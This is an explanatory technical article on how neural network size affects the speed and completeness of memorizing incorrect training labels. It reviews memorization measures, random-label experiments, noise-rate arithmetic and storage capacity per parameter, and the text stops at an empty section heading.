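# Why larger neural networks memorize incorrect labels faster and more completely

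## What it means for a network to memorize a wrong label

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which are set by training on examples. In classification, the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The labels may come from paid annotators, other programs or text on the web, and some of them are wrong. Networks can still learn to reproduce wrong labels, and larger networks usually do so in fewer training steps and for a greater share of the examples. The subject drew wide interest after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary image classifiers could fit random labels.

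Researchers use "memorize" to mean several different things, and they have studied several kinds of wrong label. A result for one combination of meaning and label type may not apply to another.

### How training works

The adjustable values are the network's parameters, which are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes them to the next layer. Depth is the number of layers (a network with five hidden layers and one output layer has depth 6, by the convention in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*), and width is the number of units in a layer. Increasing either adds parameters. A "larger" network nearly always means one with more parameters. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on small images had between about 1.2 and 1.7 million, while language models can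 have many billions.

Training usually starts from random parameter values and proceeds in repeated steps. In each step, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a loss function computes a number, the loss, that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Backpropagation then calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and the training program shifts each parameter slightly in that direction. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. This method is called gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so with 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps.

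Training does not check whether the labels are correct. The loss depends on the label in the dataset, whatever the photograph shows, so training on a photograph of a cat labeled "ship" adjusts the parameters to make the network more likely to predict "ship" for that photograph.

Language models are usually trained in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text, and the "label" is the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting parameter values on a smaller dataset made for a particular purpose, such as questions with graded answers. A pretrained model may therefore already answer a question correctly before it is trained on the wrong label, whereas a network with random parameters makes no useful predictions. The best-known experiments with random labels start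 from random parameters, so their numbers may not hold for fine-tuning.

### Speed and completeness

"Faster" and "more completely" are separate claims. Speed means how few steps or epochs a network needs to reach a set level of fit. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, counted the epochs until a network correctly predicted 100% of its training labels. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, used a more flexible measure for language models, T(N, τ), which is the smallest number of times each training example must be shown to a model with N parameters before it correctly predicts a fraction τ of the training tokens. For a text collection too large to go through repeatedly, they counted gradient steps and measured the fit on the current batch.

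Which network memorizes faster can depend on the level of memorization chosen as the threshold. A small model may reach a low threshold first and a high one last, as Tirumala and colleagues saw in one of their settings, so a claim about speed needs to include the threshold. The number of training steps is also a poor measure of time, because a larger network does more arithmetic in every step and may take longer even if it needs half as many.

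Completeness is the share of wrong labels that the network fits by the end of training. If one network fits every wrong label in 30 epochs and another does so in 200, they differ only in speed. A small network can also fit its first few thousand wrong labels as quickly as a large one and then stall.

How many wrong labels a network can memorize depends on its capacity, meaning the number of arbitrary input-label pairs that it can fit under a given training procedure. Arpit and colleagues define "effective capacity" to include only the functions that a network can reach with a specified way of training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 1.4 million parameters, fitted 99.82% of a set of random labels. The same network failed to converge on random labels when it was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. So parameter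 count alone does not determine how many wrong labels a network will fit.

### Three measures of memorization

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions of memorization from the literature, and there are others. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), for example, treats an image as memorized once the network gives any class a probability above a threshold of 95%. Three measures matter most for understanding how network size affects memorization.

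In the simplest sense, a network memorizes a label when it fits it, meaning that it predicts that label for the training example. Training accuracy is the share of training examples whose labels the network fits. It takes almost no computation to measure, and many papers use "memorized" in just this sense. But training accuracy is the same whether the network fits the label "cat" because it has learned what cats look like or because it has stored something peculiar to that one photograph.

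Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a measure that separates the two. Suppose a training procedure A runs on a dataset S, and example i in that dataset has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The memorization score of the example is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the random initial weights. The score is the chance that the network predicts the label after training with the example, minus the chance after training without it. It is typically between 0 and 1, and Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

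The score has a useful link to a more familiar quantity. Its second term is accuracy on an example outside the training set, so the average score, taken over the examples and over possible datasets, equals the expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new examples. A network that fits all its training labels and predicts 80% of new ones has an average score of about 0.2. (The new labels have to come from the same source as the old ones, errors included, or the equality breaks.)

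Applying the definition directly would require removing each example in turn and retraining many times, which for 50,000 examples would mean millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it, so each network contributes to the score of every example. They used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for the much bigger ImageNet. Lukasik and colleagues had to repeat the process for every network size, so they used only 400 runs per setting and accepted less precise scores.

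Scores from different studies are not always on the same scale, either. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adapts Feldman's score to networks that predict the sum of several digits. Because the output is a number and not a class, the adapted score uses the change in loss instead of the change in accuracy. For examples containing a digit that was rare in training, it averaged 2.41 and reached 80.38, both impossible on the original scale.

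The third measure, exact memorization, comes from language models. Tirumala and colleagues count a position in the training text as memorized if the model's most probable next token, given the text before it, is the token that actually follows. The measure for a whole dataset is

M(f) = (positions where the top prediction of model f is the actual token) / (all positions)

They note that this measure could also be seen as accuracy, and it is in effect training accuracy with tokens as labels. If a model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris", that counts toward its score whether or not it has ever trained on that sentence. The model is also given the true preceding text for each prediction, so it can score highly without being able to recite a passage unaided.

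The table gives rough values for an imagined network that fits every one of its training labels.

| Training example | Chance of predicting the label, trained with the example | Chance, trained without it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat, label "cat" | 1 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cat in a pose unlike any other in the dataset, label "cat" | 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat, label "ship", picked by chance | 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
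| Truck with the label "automobile", a common mistake in the dataset | 1 | in between | in between |
| Long text with a wrong label, in a dataset where all long texts have wrong labels | 1 | near 1 | near 0 |

Training accuracy corresponds to the second column, which is the same in every row. The memorization score varies between rows, but it does not identify the wrong labels. The cat in the odd pose has a right label and a high score, and Feldman and Zhang found both unusual examples and mislabeled ones among the high-scoring images in real datasets. In the last row, the label is wrong but the score is close to zero, so the network fits the label without memorizing it. The two measures can move in opposite directions as networks grow, since Lukasik and colleagues observed the average score falling among networks that already fitted nearly everything.

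### Random labels, human mistakes and a weaker model's errors

Whether fitting a wrong label is evidence of memorization depends on where the label came from. If a roll of a ten-sided die assigns the label "ship" to a photograph of a cat, neither the photograph nor any rule learned from the other examples could predict that label. Feldman and Zhang point out that a network can fit such a label only by memorizing it. In a dataset where every label is random, a network trained without the photograph would still guess "ship" one time in ten, so fitting the label gives a memorization score of about 0.9. Where most labels are right, that network would answer "cat", so the score is close to 1.

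Even with random labels, fitting an example doesn't quite prove that the network memorized its label. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and found that its outputs for some randomly labeled examples matched the assigned labels more consistently than chance would explain. To them, this suggested that the network was making some use of shared patterns, presumably because a few similar images had happened to draw the same label. The other examples also determine whether the dataset contradicts a wrong label. If a mislabeled cat is one of thousands of similar cats, the rest of the dataset contradicts its label, and Feldman notes that memorizing it is unnecessary and can do harm, but if the cat is the only example of its kind, nothing in the dataset contradicts the label.

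Human labeling errors are more systematic. Wei and colleagues had three paid workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the answers with the official labels. The workers most often confused trucks and automobiles, labeling roughly 25 to 30% of each as the other, and when they mislabeled an animal, they usually chose another animal. Within a class, the errors also depended on the image. When the researchers sorted each class into five groups of similar images, the pattern of errors differed between groups, and they rejected the hypothesis that errors were independent of the image with a p-value around 10⁻³⁶.

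A network trained without one particular mislabeled truck might therefore still call it an automobile, because it has seen many similar trucks with that label. The network fits human mistakes partly by learning a rule and partly by memorizing, and we can't tell the proportions from training accuracy. The noise rate, meaning the share of labels that are wrong, depends on how the workers' answers are combined. It was 9% under majority vote, about 18% for a single worker, and 40% when Wei and colleagues deliberately kept a wrong answer wherever there was one. In the companion set with 100 classes, some of the "mistakes" are disputable. For example, pictures of a man holding a flatfish are officially labeled "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man".

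A weaker model's errors can be even more regular. For example, a small program that rates film reviews might take the word "bad" as a sign of a negative review. It would then label "not bad at all" as negative every time. A more capable model trained on these labels can learn this error as a rule and apply it to reviews that neither model has seen. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak supervisor to supply the labels and a strong student to train on them.

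An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the difference between following a rule and memorizing examples. They built a supervisor out of a subset of the student's own features (the internal numbers that a model computes from a question), so that the student could in principle reproduce every mistake by following a rule. On new questions, the student agreed with the supervisor considerably more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors. It had never trained on those questions, so it could not have memorized those errors. Burns and colleagues also made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, and the student trained on these was substantially more accurate than its labels.

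So a network can learn quite different things from two datasets with equal noise rates. This also means a student can learn a supervisor's errors in less than one epoch, before it has seen any example twice, which isn't what most people mean by memorizing.

### How many wrong labels a training accuracy implies

When labels are randomized, one can calculate the minimum number of wrong labels a network has fitted from its training accuracy alone. For example, a dataset might have 50,000 images in ten equal classes, with 40% of the labels redrawn uniformly from all ten classes. Zhang and colleagues partly corrupted their data in the same way, except that they gave each image an independent chance of having its label redrawn.

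The redraw replaces 20,000 of the 50,000 labels, but about 2,000 of these, or one in ten, get the correct class by chance. That leaves about 18,000 wrong labels, so the noise rate is 36% rather than 40%. A classifier that predicts the true class of every image matches the 30,000 original labels and the 2,000 redrawn labels that are correct, so its training accuracy is 64%.

In a training set with 32,000 right labels and 18,000 wrong ones, a network can only exceed 64% training accuracy by fitting wrong labels. At 90% accuracy it has fitted 45,000 labels, so at least 13,000 of them are wrong. At 100% it has fitted all 18,000 wrong labels. The 13,000 figure is a minimum because a network that misses some right labels must fit more wrong ones to reach the same accuracy. For the same reason, a network with training accuracy below 64% may still have fitted some wrong labels.

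A few of these matches could be accidental. A classifier that has memorized nothing and classifies 85% of images correctly will get about 2,700 of the 18,000 wrong, and each error has a one-in-nine chance of matching the random label. That makes about 300 accidental matches, far too few to account for 13,000.

If a fraction p of the labels is redrawn at random among K equally common classes, the perfect classifier fits 1 − p(K − 1)/K of the labels. At p = 0.4, that is 80% for two classes and 60.4% for a hundred. Papers define the noise rate differently, so comparing their results requires checking which definition each one uses. In the "symmetric noise" that Wei and colleagues describe, a corrupted label always moves to one of the other classes, so 40% noise means 20,000 wrong labels and the perfect classifier fits only 60%.

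The same arithmetic gives a minimum for the memorization score. No rule can predict labels from this source correctly more than 64% of the time, so a network of any size that reaches 100% on the training set has an expected average score of at least 0.36. The networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 reached 100% at every level of corruption they tried. When all the networks in a comparison reach 100%, they have memorized the labels equally completely, and large and small networks can differ only in how many epochs they took.

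## How network size changes the time needed to fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues devised the random-label test. They trained each network on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, they used three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and two multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The convolutional networks were two versions of Inception and a small AlexNet.

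| Network | Parameters | Random training labels fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet with random labels from 1,000 classes. It fitted 95.20% of about 1.28 million labels, and they thought tuning the training settings might have brought it to 100%.

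Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by what they call a "small constant factor". The networks needed several passes through the data before they began to fit the random labels, and then converged quickly. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained a different convolutional network on CIFAR-10. From curves fitted to their measurements, they estimated that reaching 95% training accuracy on the full dataset takes about 12 epochs with true labels and 36 with random ones, a factor of three. Training takes less time when only some of the labels are random. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, found that an AlexNet's convergence time on CIFAR-10 rose with the number of random labels they added.

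Zhang and colleagues did not vary network size systematically. The smallest of their five CIFAR-10 networks, a perceptron, left the most random labels unlearned, about 330 of 50,000, but the largest had only 1.4 times as many parameters. The networks also differed in depth, design and starting learning rate, which was 0.1 for the small Inception and 0.01 for AlexNet and the perceptrons. So their experiments show how long random labels take to fit compared with true ones, but not whether a larger network fits random labels sooner.

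### Hidden units and training time on MNIST

Arpit and colleagues trained two-layer perceptrons on 50,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They varied the number of hidden units and the noise level, and compared how many epochs the networks needed to reach 100% training accuracy. In a companion experiment, they kept 4,096 units per layer and varied the number of training examples.

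Networks with more hidden units needed fewer epochs to fit the training data, up to a limit. The gain was larger for noisy data, where training time kept falling over a wider range of network sizes. On real digits, extra units soon stopped helping, since a fairly small network can already find the patterns that most digits share. Adding training examples slowed the fitting, much more so on noisy data.

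This timing experiment, though, replaced inputs with noise and kept the original labels. At a noise level of 40%, for example, 40% of the training images would be random pixel values with the same mean and variance as the real data, each with the label of the digit it replaced. The network has to fit an arbitrary pairing, as it does with a random label. But an image of random pixels looks like nothing else in the dataset, so no other example contradicts its label, whereas thousands of ordinary sevens would contradict a "7" labeled "3".

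Whether this makes random inputs quicker to fit than random labels seems to depend on the training settings. Zhang and colleagues' network started converging sooner on random pixels, and they suggested that random inputs are easier to separate than natural images of the same class. In Attri and Guth's experiments, random pixels needed slightly fewer epochs than random labels on large datasets when the batch size was small. With large batches and a higher learning rate, the same network fitted all the random labels within 100 epochs but did not fit every random-pixel image. The result on hidden units is therefore good evidence about arbitrary pairings in general, but weaker evidence about wrong labels on recognizable images.

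Arpit and colleagues also measured accuracy on validation images held out of training. With clean MNIST, 4,096 hidden units were enough for nearly the best accuracy. When the training set included noisy examples, the network had to be larger to reach its best validation accuracy. This is surprising because the traditional advice for noisy data is to use a smaller network that can't fit the noise. They hypothesize that a network with spare capacity can fit the noisy examples in a way that interferes less with what it learns from the real ones. The pattern held on CIFAR-10 when they replaced inputs with noise, but with random labels they found no relationship between size and validation accuracy.

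### Wrong answers in modular arithmetic

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested this more directly by varying network size on data with incorrect labels. Their main task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and replaced some of the training answers with a different number picked at random, at noise rates of up to 80%.

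The networks had one hidden layer with between 17 and 4,097 units, or about 5,900 to 1.39 million parameters. Liu and Lu trained most of them for 200,000 epochs, using the whole training set at every step. They mainly used AdamW, a version of gradient descent that rescales the update to each parameter, and repeated the experiments with Adam and Muon. Plain gradient descent was very slow on this task and sensitive to its settings.

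Larger networks fitted the training labels, including the wrong ones, in fewer steps with all three main optimizers. This is the clearest evidence for the speed claim with real label noise, but the task is artificial and the networks are tiny by current standards. Increasing size also doesn't help when a network's design prevents it from producing the required answers. Liu and Lu tested a version whose first layer treated both numbers identically, so it had to give the same answer to 5 + 9 and 9 + 5. When random errors gave those two sums different labels, the network could not fit both at any width.

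They also found that the wrong labels were fitted slightly before the right ones, most clearly at low noise rates. Most studies of images report the opposite order. Their explanation starts from the gradients at the beginning of training. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss summed over the n_c examples with right labels, and g_n the same for the n_n examples with wrong labels. A small step along the combined gradient reduces the average loss in the two groups at rates proportional to

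s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n) / n_c  and  s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / n_n

Liu and Lu observed that g_c and g_n partly opposed each other, but both rates were positive, so early steps helped both groups. They argue that when there are few wrong labels, dividing by the small n_n gives each of them a stronger push. Small batches should weaken the effect, since each batch contains different wrong labels and a step that helps with one batch generally won't help with the next.

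I don't think the division can be the whole story, because a smaller group also has a smaller total gradient.

 The order depends on how large and how well aligned the two gradients are, which varies with the task.

Liu and Lu present a test on MNIST as evidence that the order isn't specific to arithmetic. They trained a three-layer network with full batches and compared the two groups after the first and second steps. However, nearly all of the wrong labels the network fitted were accidental matches. With ten digits, each misclassification has a one-in-nine chance of matching the wrong label, so a network that misclassifies 97% of images will match about 10.8% of the wrong labels.

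| Noise rate | Step | Right labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Accidental matches expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, define a chance level as the share of wrong labels a network would match if its predictions did not depend on which examples were mislabeled. Ignoring this level shifted the estimated memorization times in their own MNIST experiments. The MNIST check therefore gives little support to the claim that wrong labels come first. The arithmetic result still holds, because with 112 possible wrong answers, accidental matches stay below 1%.

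The networks still learned to add, even though they fit the wrong labels quickly. A network of this shape can do modular addition using hidden units that each compute the square of cos(θa + α) + cos(θb + β), where a and b are the two numbers, θ is a multiple of 2π/113, and α and β are fixed offsets. Expanding the square produces a term cos(θ(a + b) + α + β), which depends only on the sum of a and b. If the unit's output weight for each candidate answer k is cos(θk + α + β), multiplying the two gives a term proportional to cos(θ(a + b − k)). This term is largest when k is the right answer, and the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up many units with different offsets.

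Liu and Lu's main networks used a different nonlinear function, for which nobody has an exact solution, but their weights followed nearly the same wave pattern. For each hidden unit, the researchers found the strongest frequency in its output weights and removed all other frequencies from its input and output weights. At 80% noise, the original network did badly on new sums, while the filtered one was almost perfectly accurate. The removed part mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The method worked less completely on a transformer, the design behind most language models. Filtering raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it fitted from 100% to 36.8%.

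This filter requires knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves. Accuracy improved much less when Liu and Lu instead removed whole units based on a score that can be computed without that knowledge. The rule and the memorized errors share the same units, so there is no obvious way to separate them in an ordinary task.

### Steps, epochs and total computation

When the dataset and batch size stay fixed, a network that needs half the epochs also needs half the steps. The claim that larger networks memorize faster therefore holds equally well in epochs or steps within Liu and Lu's experiments, and within those of Arpit and colleagues if the batch size stayed the same.

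The two units come apart when the dataset or batch size changes. Attri and Guth trained one network on between 3,125 and 50,000 randomly labeled images with a batch size of 108. Their fitted curve for the number of epochs to 95% training accuracy is

t(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of images, a is about 34.7 and b is roughly 75,000. That gives about 59 epochs for the smallest dataset and 36 for the largest. But an epoch has 29 steps in the small dataset and 463 in the large one, so the number of steps rises from about 1,700 to 16,800. The larger dataset is faster in epochs and ten times slower in steps. (Arpit and colleagues found that larger datasets took more epochs too. They used perceptrons, noisy inputs and a 100% threshold, and nobody has shown which of these differences matters.)

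Batch size can change the step count even more easily. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size to 1,728 and the learning rate in proportion, the same network fitted all 50,000 random labels within 100 epochs, or at most about 2,900 steps. Each step processed 16 times as many images, so most of the reduction in steps came from doing more work in each one.

Larger networks also do more work per step. For a perceptron, the arithmetic for one example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the total for a training run is about

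C = c × N × n × E

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of examples, E the number of epochs and c a constant. If doubling N cuts E by a third, the larger network finishes in fewer epochs but does a third more arithmetic. It only saves computation if E falls by more than half.

In Liu and Lu's networks, doubling the hidden units doubles the parameters. With two hidden layers, doubling the width more than doubles the parameters, because the number of connections between the layers grows with the square of the width. For MNIST images of 784 pixels, going from 2,048 to 4,096 units per layer raises the parameter count from about 5.8 million to 20 million, so the number of epochs would have to fall by a factor of more than 3.4 to keep the total computation from increasing.

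None of these studies compares total computation across network sizes. However, Arpit and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, extra units stop reducing the number of epochs, so any further increase in size increases total computation. A larger network might need less computation than one that can barely fit the labels, since the smaller network may need a great many epochs. Elapsed time doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to computation, because graphics processors do much of a wide layer's arithmetic in parallel. A network with twice the parameters may therefore take less than twice as long per step.

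### Learning rate and parameterization

Comparing networks of different widths at the same learning rate doesn't isolate the effect of size. Suppose a network's output is the sum of w_j × h_j over M hidden units, where h_j is the value of unit j and w_j its output weight. One step of gradient descent on an example with error e and learning rate η changes each w_j by η × e × h_j. The output then changes by

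η × e × (h_1² + h_2² + … + h_M²)

If the units have values of similar size, doubling M doubles this sum. The wider network then moves about twice as far toward the label in one step, much as the narrower one would if its learning rate were doubled. Adam has a similar problem because it moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, so changes to more parameters add up to a larger total change.

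Arpit and colleagues used a default learning rate of 0.01 for their perceptrons, and Liu and Lu used a default of 0.001 with AdamW. Neither paper describes adjusting the learning rate for width. Some of the speed-up they saw in wider networks may therefore come from larger effective steps. A small network could also take larger steps with a higher learning rate, at least until training became unstable. Repeating the experiment with several optimizers doesn't fix this problem if each optimizer uses the same learning rate at every width.

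Training settings matter a good deal even for a single network. When Achille and colleagues changed only the batch size for their AlexNet, the convergence time changed. In their theory, the expected time grows exponentially with the complexity of the task divided by a constant D, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The measured times followed the predicted trend, though Achille and colleagues had fitted the constants to the same data. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyze a simplified model in which learning adjusts the weight given to fixed measures of similarity between inputs. Multiplying all the similarities by a constant changes how quickly the model fits random labels but not the path it follows, so it is equivalent to changing the learning rate.

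A fairer comparison would rescale the initial parameter values and learning rates as the network widens. The choice of scaling is called the parameterization. Attri and Guth used maximal-update parameterization, which aims to keep the size of the changes in each layer stable across widths, and trained networks at eight widths, the largest 128 times the smallest. This is close to the experiment needed to test whether larger networks memorize faster, but they report fitting times for only one width. For the others, they give the training accuracy at the end of a run of at most 100 epochs, which can't distinguish a slow network from one without the capacity to fit the labels.

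Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also varied network size in experiments with real images. They trained networks with roughly 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training example on 5,600 correctly labeled cats and dogs and 1,400 automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". Their main plots show the error on new cats and dogs against the share of automobile labels not yet fitted, so they show how accuracy changes as the network memorizes but not how long memorizing takes.

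Under some parameterizations, extra width may even delay memorization. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) proves a result for two-layer networks with mean-field initialization, where each hidden unit contributes only a small part of an average. Because the output weights can grow only gradually, overfitting can't begin until a time that increases without limit as the network widens. The proof concerns idealized, continuous training and the gap between training and test error, so it doesn't give the number of steps needed to fit a set of wrong labels. It does show that wider networks don't overfit sooner under every scaling. The experiments on MNIST and modular arithmetic support the narrower claim that, with ordinary training settings and up to a limit, larger networks fit arbitrary labels in fewer steps.

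## How many wrong labels networks of different sizes can fit

### The information in a set of random labels

Even with unlimited training time, a network with too few parameters can't fit every label. A simple count gives the minimum. If a dataset has n images and K classes, there are Kⁿ ways to label it. A trained network assigns one label to each image, so it matches exactly one of those labelings. If the parameters take up B bits (binary digits) of computer memory, they have at most 2ᴮ possible settings, which can produce at most 2ᴮ different labelings. To be able to fit every possible labeling, a network would therefore need

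2ᴮ ≥ Kⁿ, which means B ≥ n log₂ K

Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes carry about 166,000 bits, because each label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, call this total the complexity of the dataset. A network whose parameters hold ten fewer bits than this can fit at most about one in a thousand of the possible labelings, even counting every setting of its parameters.

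A parameter usually takes up 32 bits, so about 5,200 parameters could store the random labels if a network could use every bit. The smallest of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had 1.2 million parameters, over 200 times as many, and still failed to fit about 330 of the labels. Its design or training must explain these misses, because it had more than enough memory.

Fitting only a share a of the labels takes fewer bits, at least

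n × [log₂ K − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂(K − 1)]

where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). For 90% of the 50,000 random labels, that comes to about 127,000 bits.

The requirement also drops when most labels are right. In the earlier example, 18,000 of 50,000 labels were wrong. A network that could already classify every image correctly with a general rule would only have to record the exceptions. Identifying which images are exceptions takes 50,000 × H(0.36), or about 47,000 bits, and recording which of the nine wrong classes each one has takes 18,000 × log₂ 9, or about 57,000 bits, for a total of about 104,000 bits. With only 2,500 wrong labels, the total would be about 22,000 bits, but the average per wrong label would rise from about 6 bits to 9 because rarer exceptions take more information to single out.

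These figures assume that the wrong labels are random. Systematic errors take less storage because they are partly predictable. If every truck were labeled "automobile", a network could fit all of those labels by changing one rule. A small network might therefore fit all the wrong labels produced by a weaker model, yet fail to fit the same number of random ones.

### Bits per parameter in trained networks

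Trained networks store far less than 32 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small language models with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 can store. They trained the models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence contained 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorizing them.

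If a model gives the actual token a probability p, an efficient code based on its predictions uses −log₂ p bits to record that token. The code uses all 11 bits if the model has memorized nothing and gives every possible token the same probability, and no bits if the model is certain of the right token. Morris and colleagues added up the bits saved across the whole dataset to measure how much the model had memorized. As they trained each model on larger datasets, this total grew and then leveled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity.

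Models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters had a capacity of close to 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits, with an average of 3.51. Those models stored each parameter in 16 bits, and using 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best parameter values. When they checked one model, the amount it memorized from each of the two largest datasets was still below the plateau after a million training steps, and they expected further training to raise it.

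Other experiments found lower rates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Song and Ye applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels rather than whole sequences. Their models, which read four random tokens and predicted one of 115 possible labels, stored about 0.785 bits per parameter.

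| Rate used | What the network stores | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 166,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum at 32 bits | Anything | 32 | 5,200 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 | 46,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts | 2 | 83,000 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 | 212,000 |

The last column gives only a rough sense of scale for image networks. A language model learns from 64 predictions per sequence, while an image classifier gets one label for an image of 3,072 numbers and has to find features that separate it from similar images. A convolutional network also applies each filter at every position in the image, so its parameters don't work like separate memory cells. Song and Ye's task is the closest of the three to labeling images, but their models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. They also trained with strong weight decay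 and dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training. Both can limit memorization, which may partly explain the models' low rate.

### Network width and dataset size on CIFAR-10

If each parameter stores a constant number of bits, a network needs twice as many parameters to memorize twice as many random labels. Attri and Guth have the most direct evidence on this for images. They trained networks of eight widths on five dataset sizes, from 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used true labels, random labels and random pixels, each with two training policies, for a total of 240 runs, 80 of them with random labels. Each run stopped when the network fitted every label or after 100 epochs.

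The networks had three convolutional layers followed by one hidden layer. In the narrowest, the convolutional layers had 2, 4 and 8 filters and the hidden layer had 16 units. The widest had 128 times as many of each. The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, and each image had the same random label in every dataset that included it. The batch size and learning rate were the same for every dataset under the fixed policy, but rose in proportion to the dataset's size under the scaled policy, which kept an epoch at about 29 steps.

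Larger sets of random labels required wider networks. Attri and Guth plotted width against dataset size n, both on logarithmic scales, and found a roughly straight boundary between the networks that fitted their labels and those that didn't. If the boundary is a line with slope s, the required width grows in proportion to nˢ.

| Data | Slope, fixed policy | Slope, scaled policy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
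| Random labels | about 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.93 |

The parameter count grows roughly as the width squared, so a slope of 0.4 means the parameters needed grow as n to the power 0.8. Doubling the number of random labels would take about 1.3 times the width and 1.7 times the parameters. A 16-fold increase, from 3,125 labels to 50,000, would take 3 times the width and 9.2 times the parameters.

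If networks stored a constant number of bits per parameter, the slope would be 0.5. A slope of 0.4 implies that networks at the boundary stored about 74% more bits per parameter on the largest dataset than on the smallest, an increase that can't continue without limit. But the experiment is too coarse to tell the two slopes apart. Each width tested was double the one before, and over the whole range of datasets the boundary would move by 1.6 doublings at a slope of 0.4 and by 2 at a slope of 0.5. Attri and Guth interpolated the boundary between the widths they tested and ran each setting only once, so chance variation could easily produce a difference that small.

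The limit of 100 epochs adds another uncertainty, because a network that missed some labels might have fitted them with more training. Under the fixed policy, 100 epochs meant about 46,000 steps on the largest dataset but only 2,900 on the smallest. In Song and Ye's experiments, the time needed to fit random labels rose exponentially with the share of the model's capacity that the labels filled. By their fitted curve, a model would reach 99% accuracy within 100 epochs only if the labels filled less than about a fifth of its capacity. That fraction may be quite different for image networks, but it suggests that they could eventually memorize many more labels than they fit in 100 epochs.

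The random-pixel results show that the boundary depends on how well gradient descent can fit the data, as well as on how much the parameters can hold. Attri and Guth replaced the images with random pixels but kept the original labels. Given these meaningless images, the labels carry as much information as random labels do given real images. The slope should therefore be the same under the counting argument, but the measured slope was steeper. Training on random pixels was sometimes unstable, and under the scaled policy even a fairly wide network failed to fit 12,500 or more of these images within the limit.

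### How memorized labels share a network

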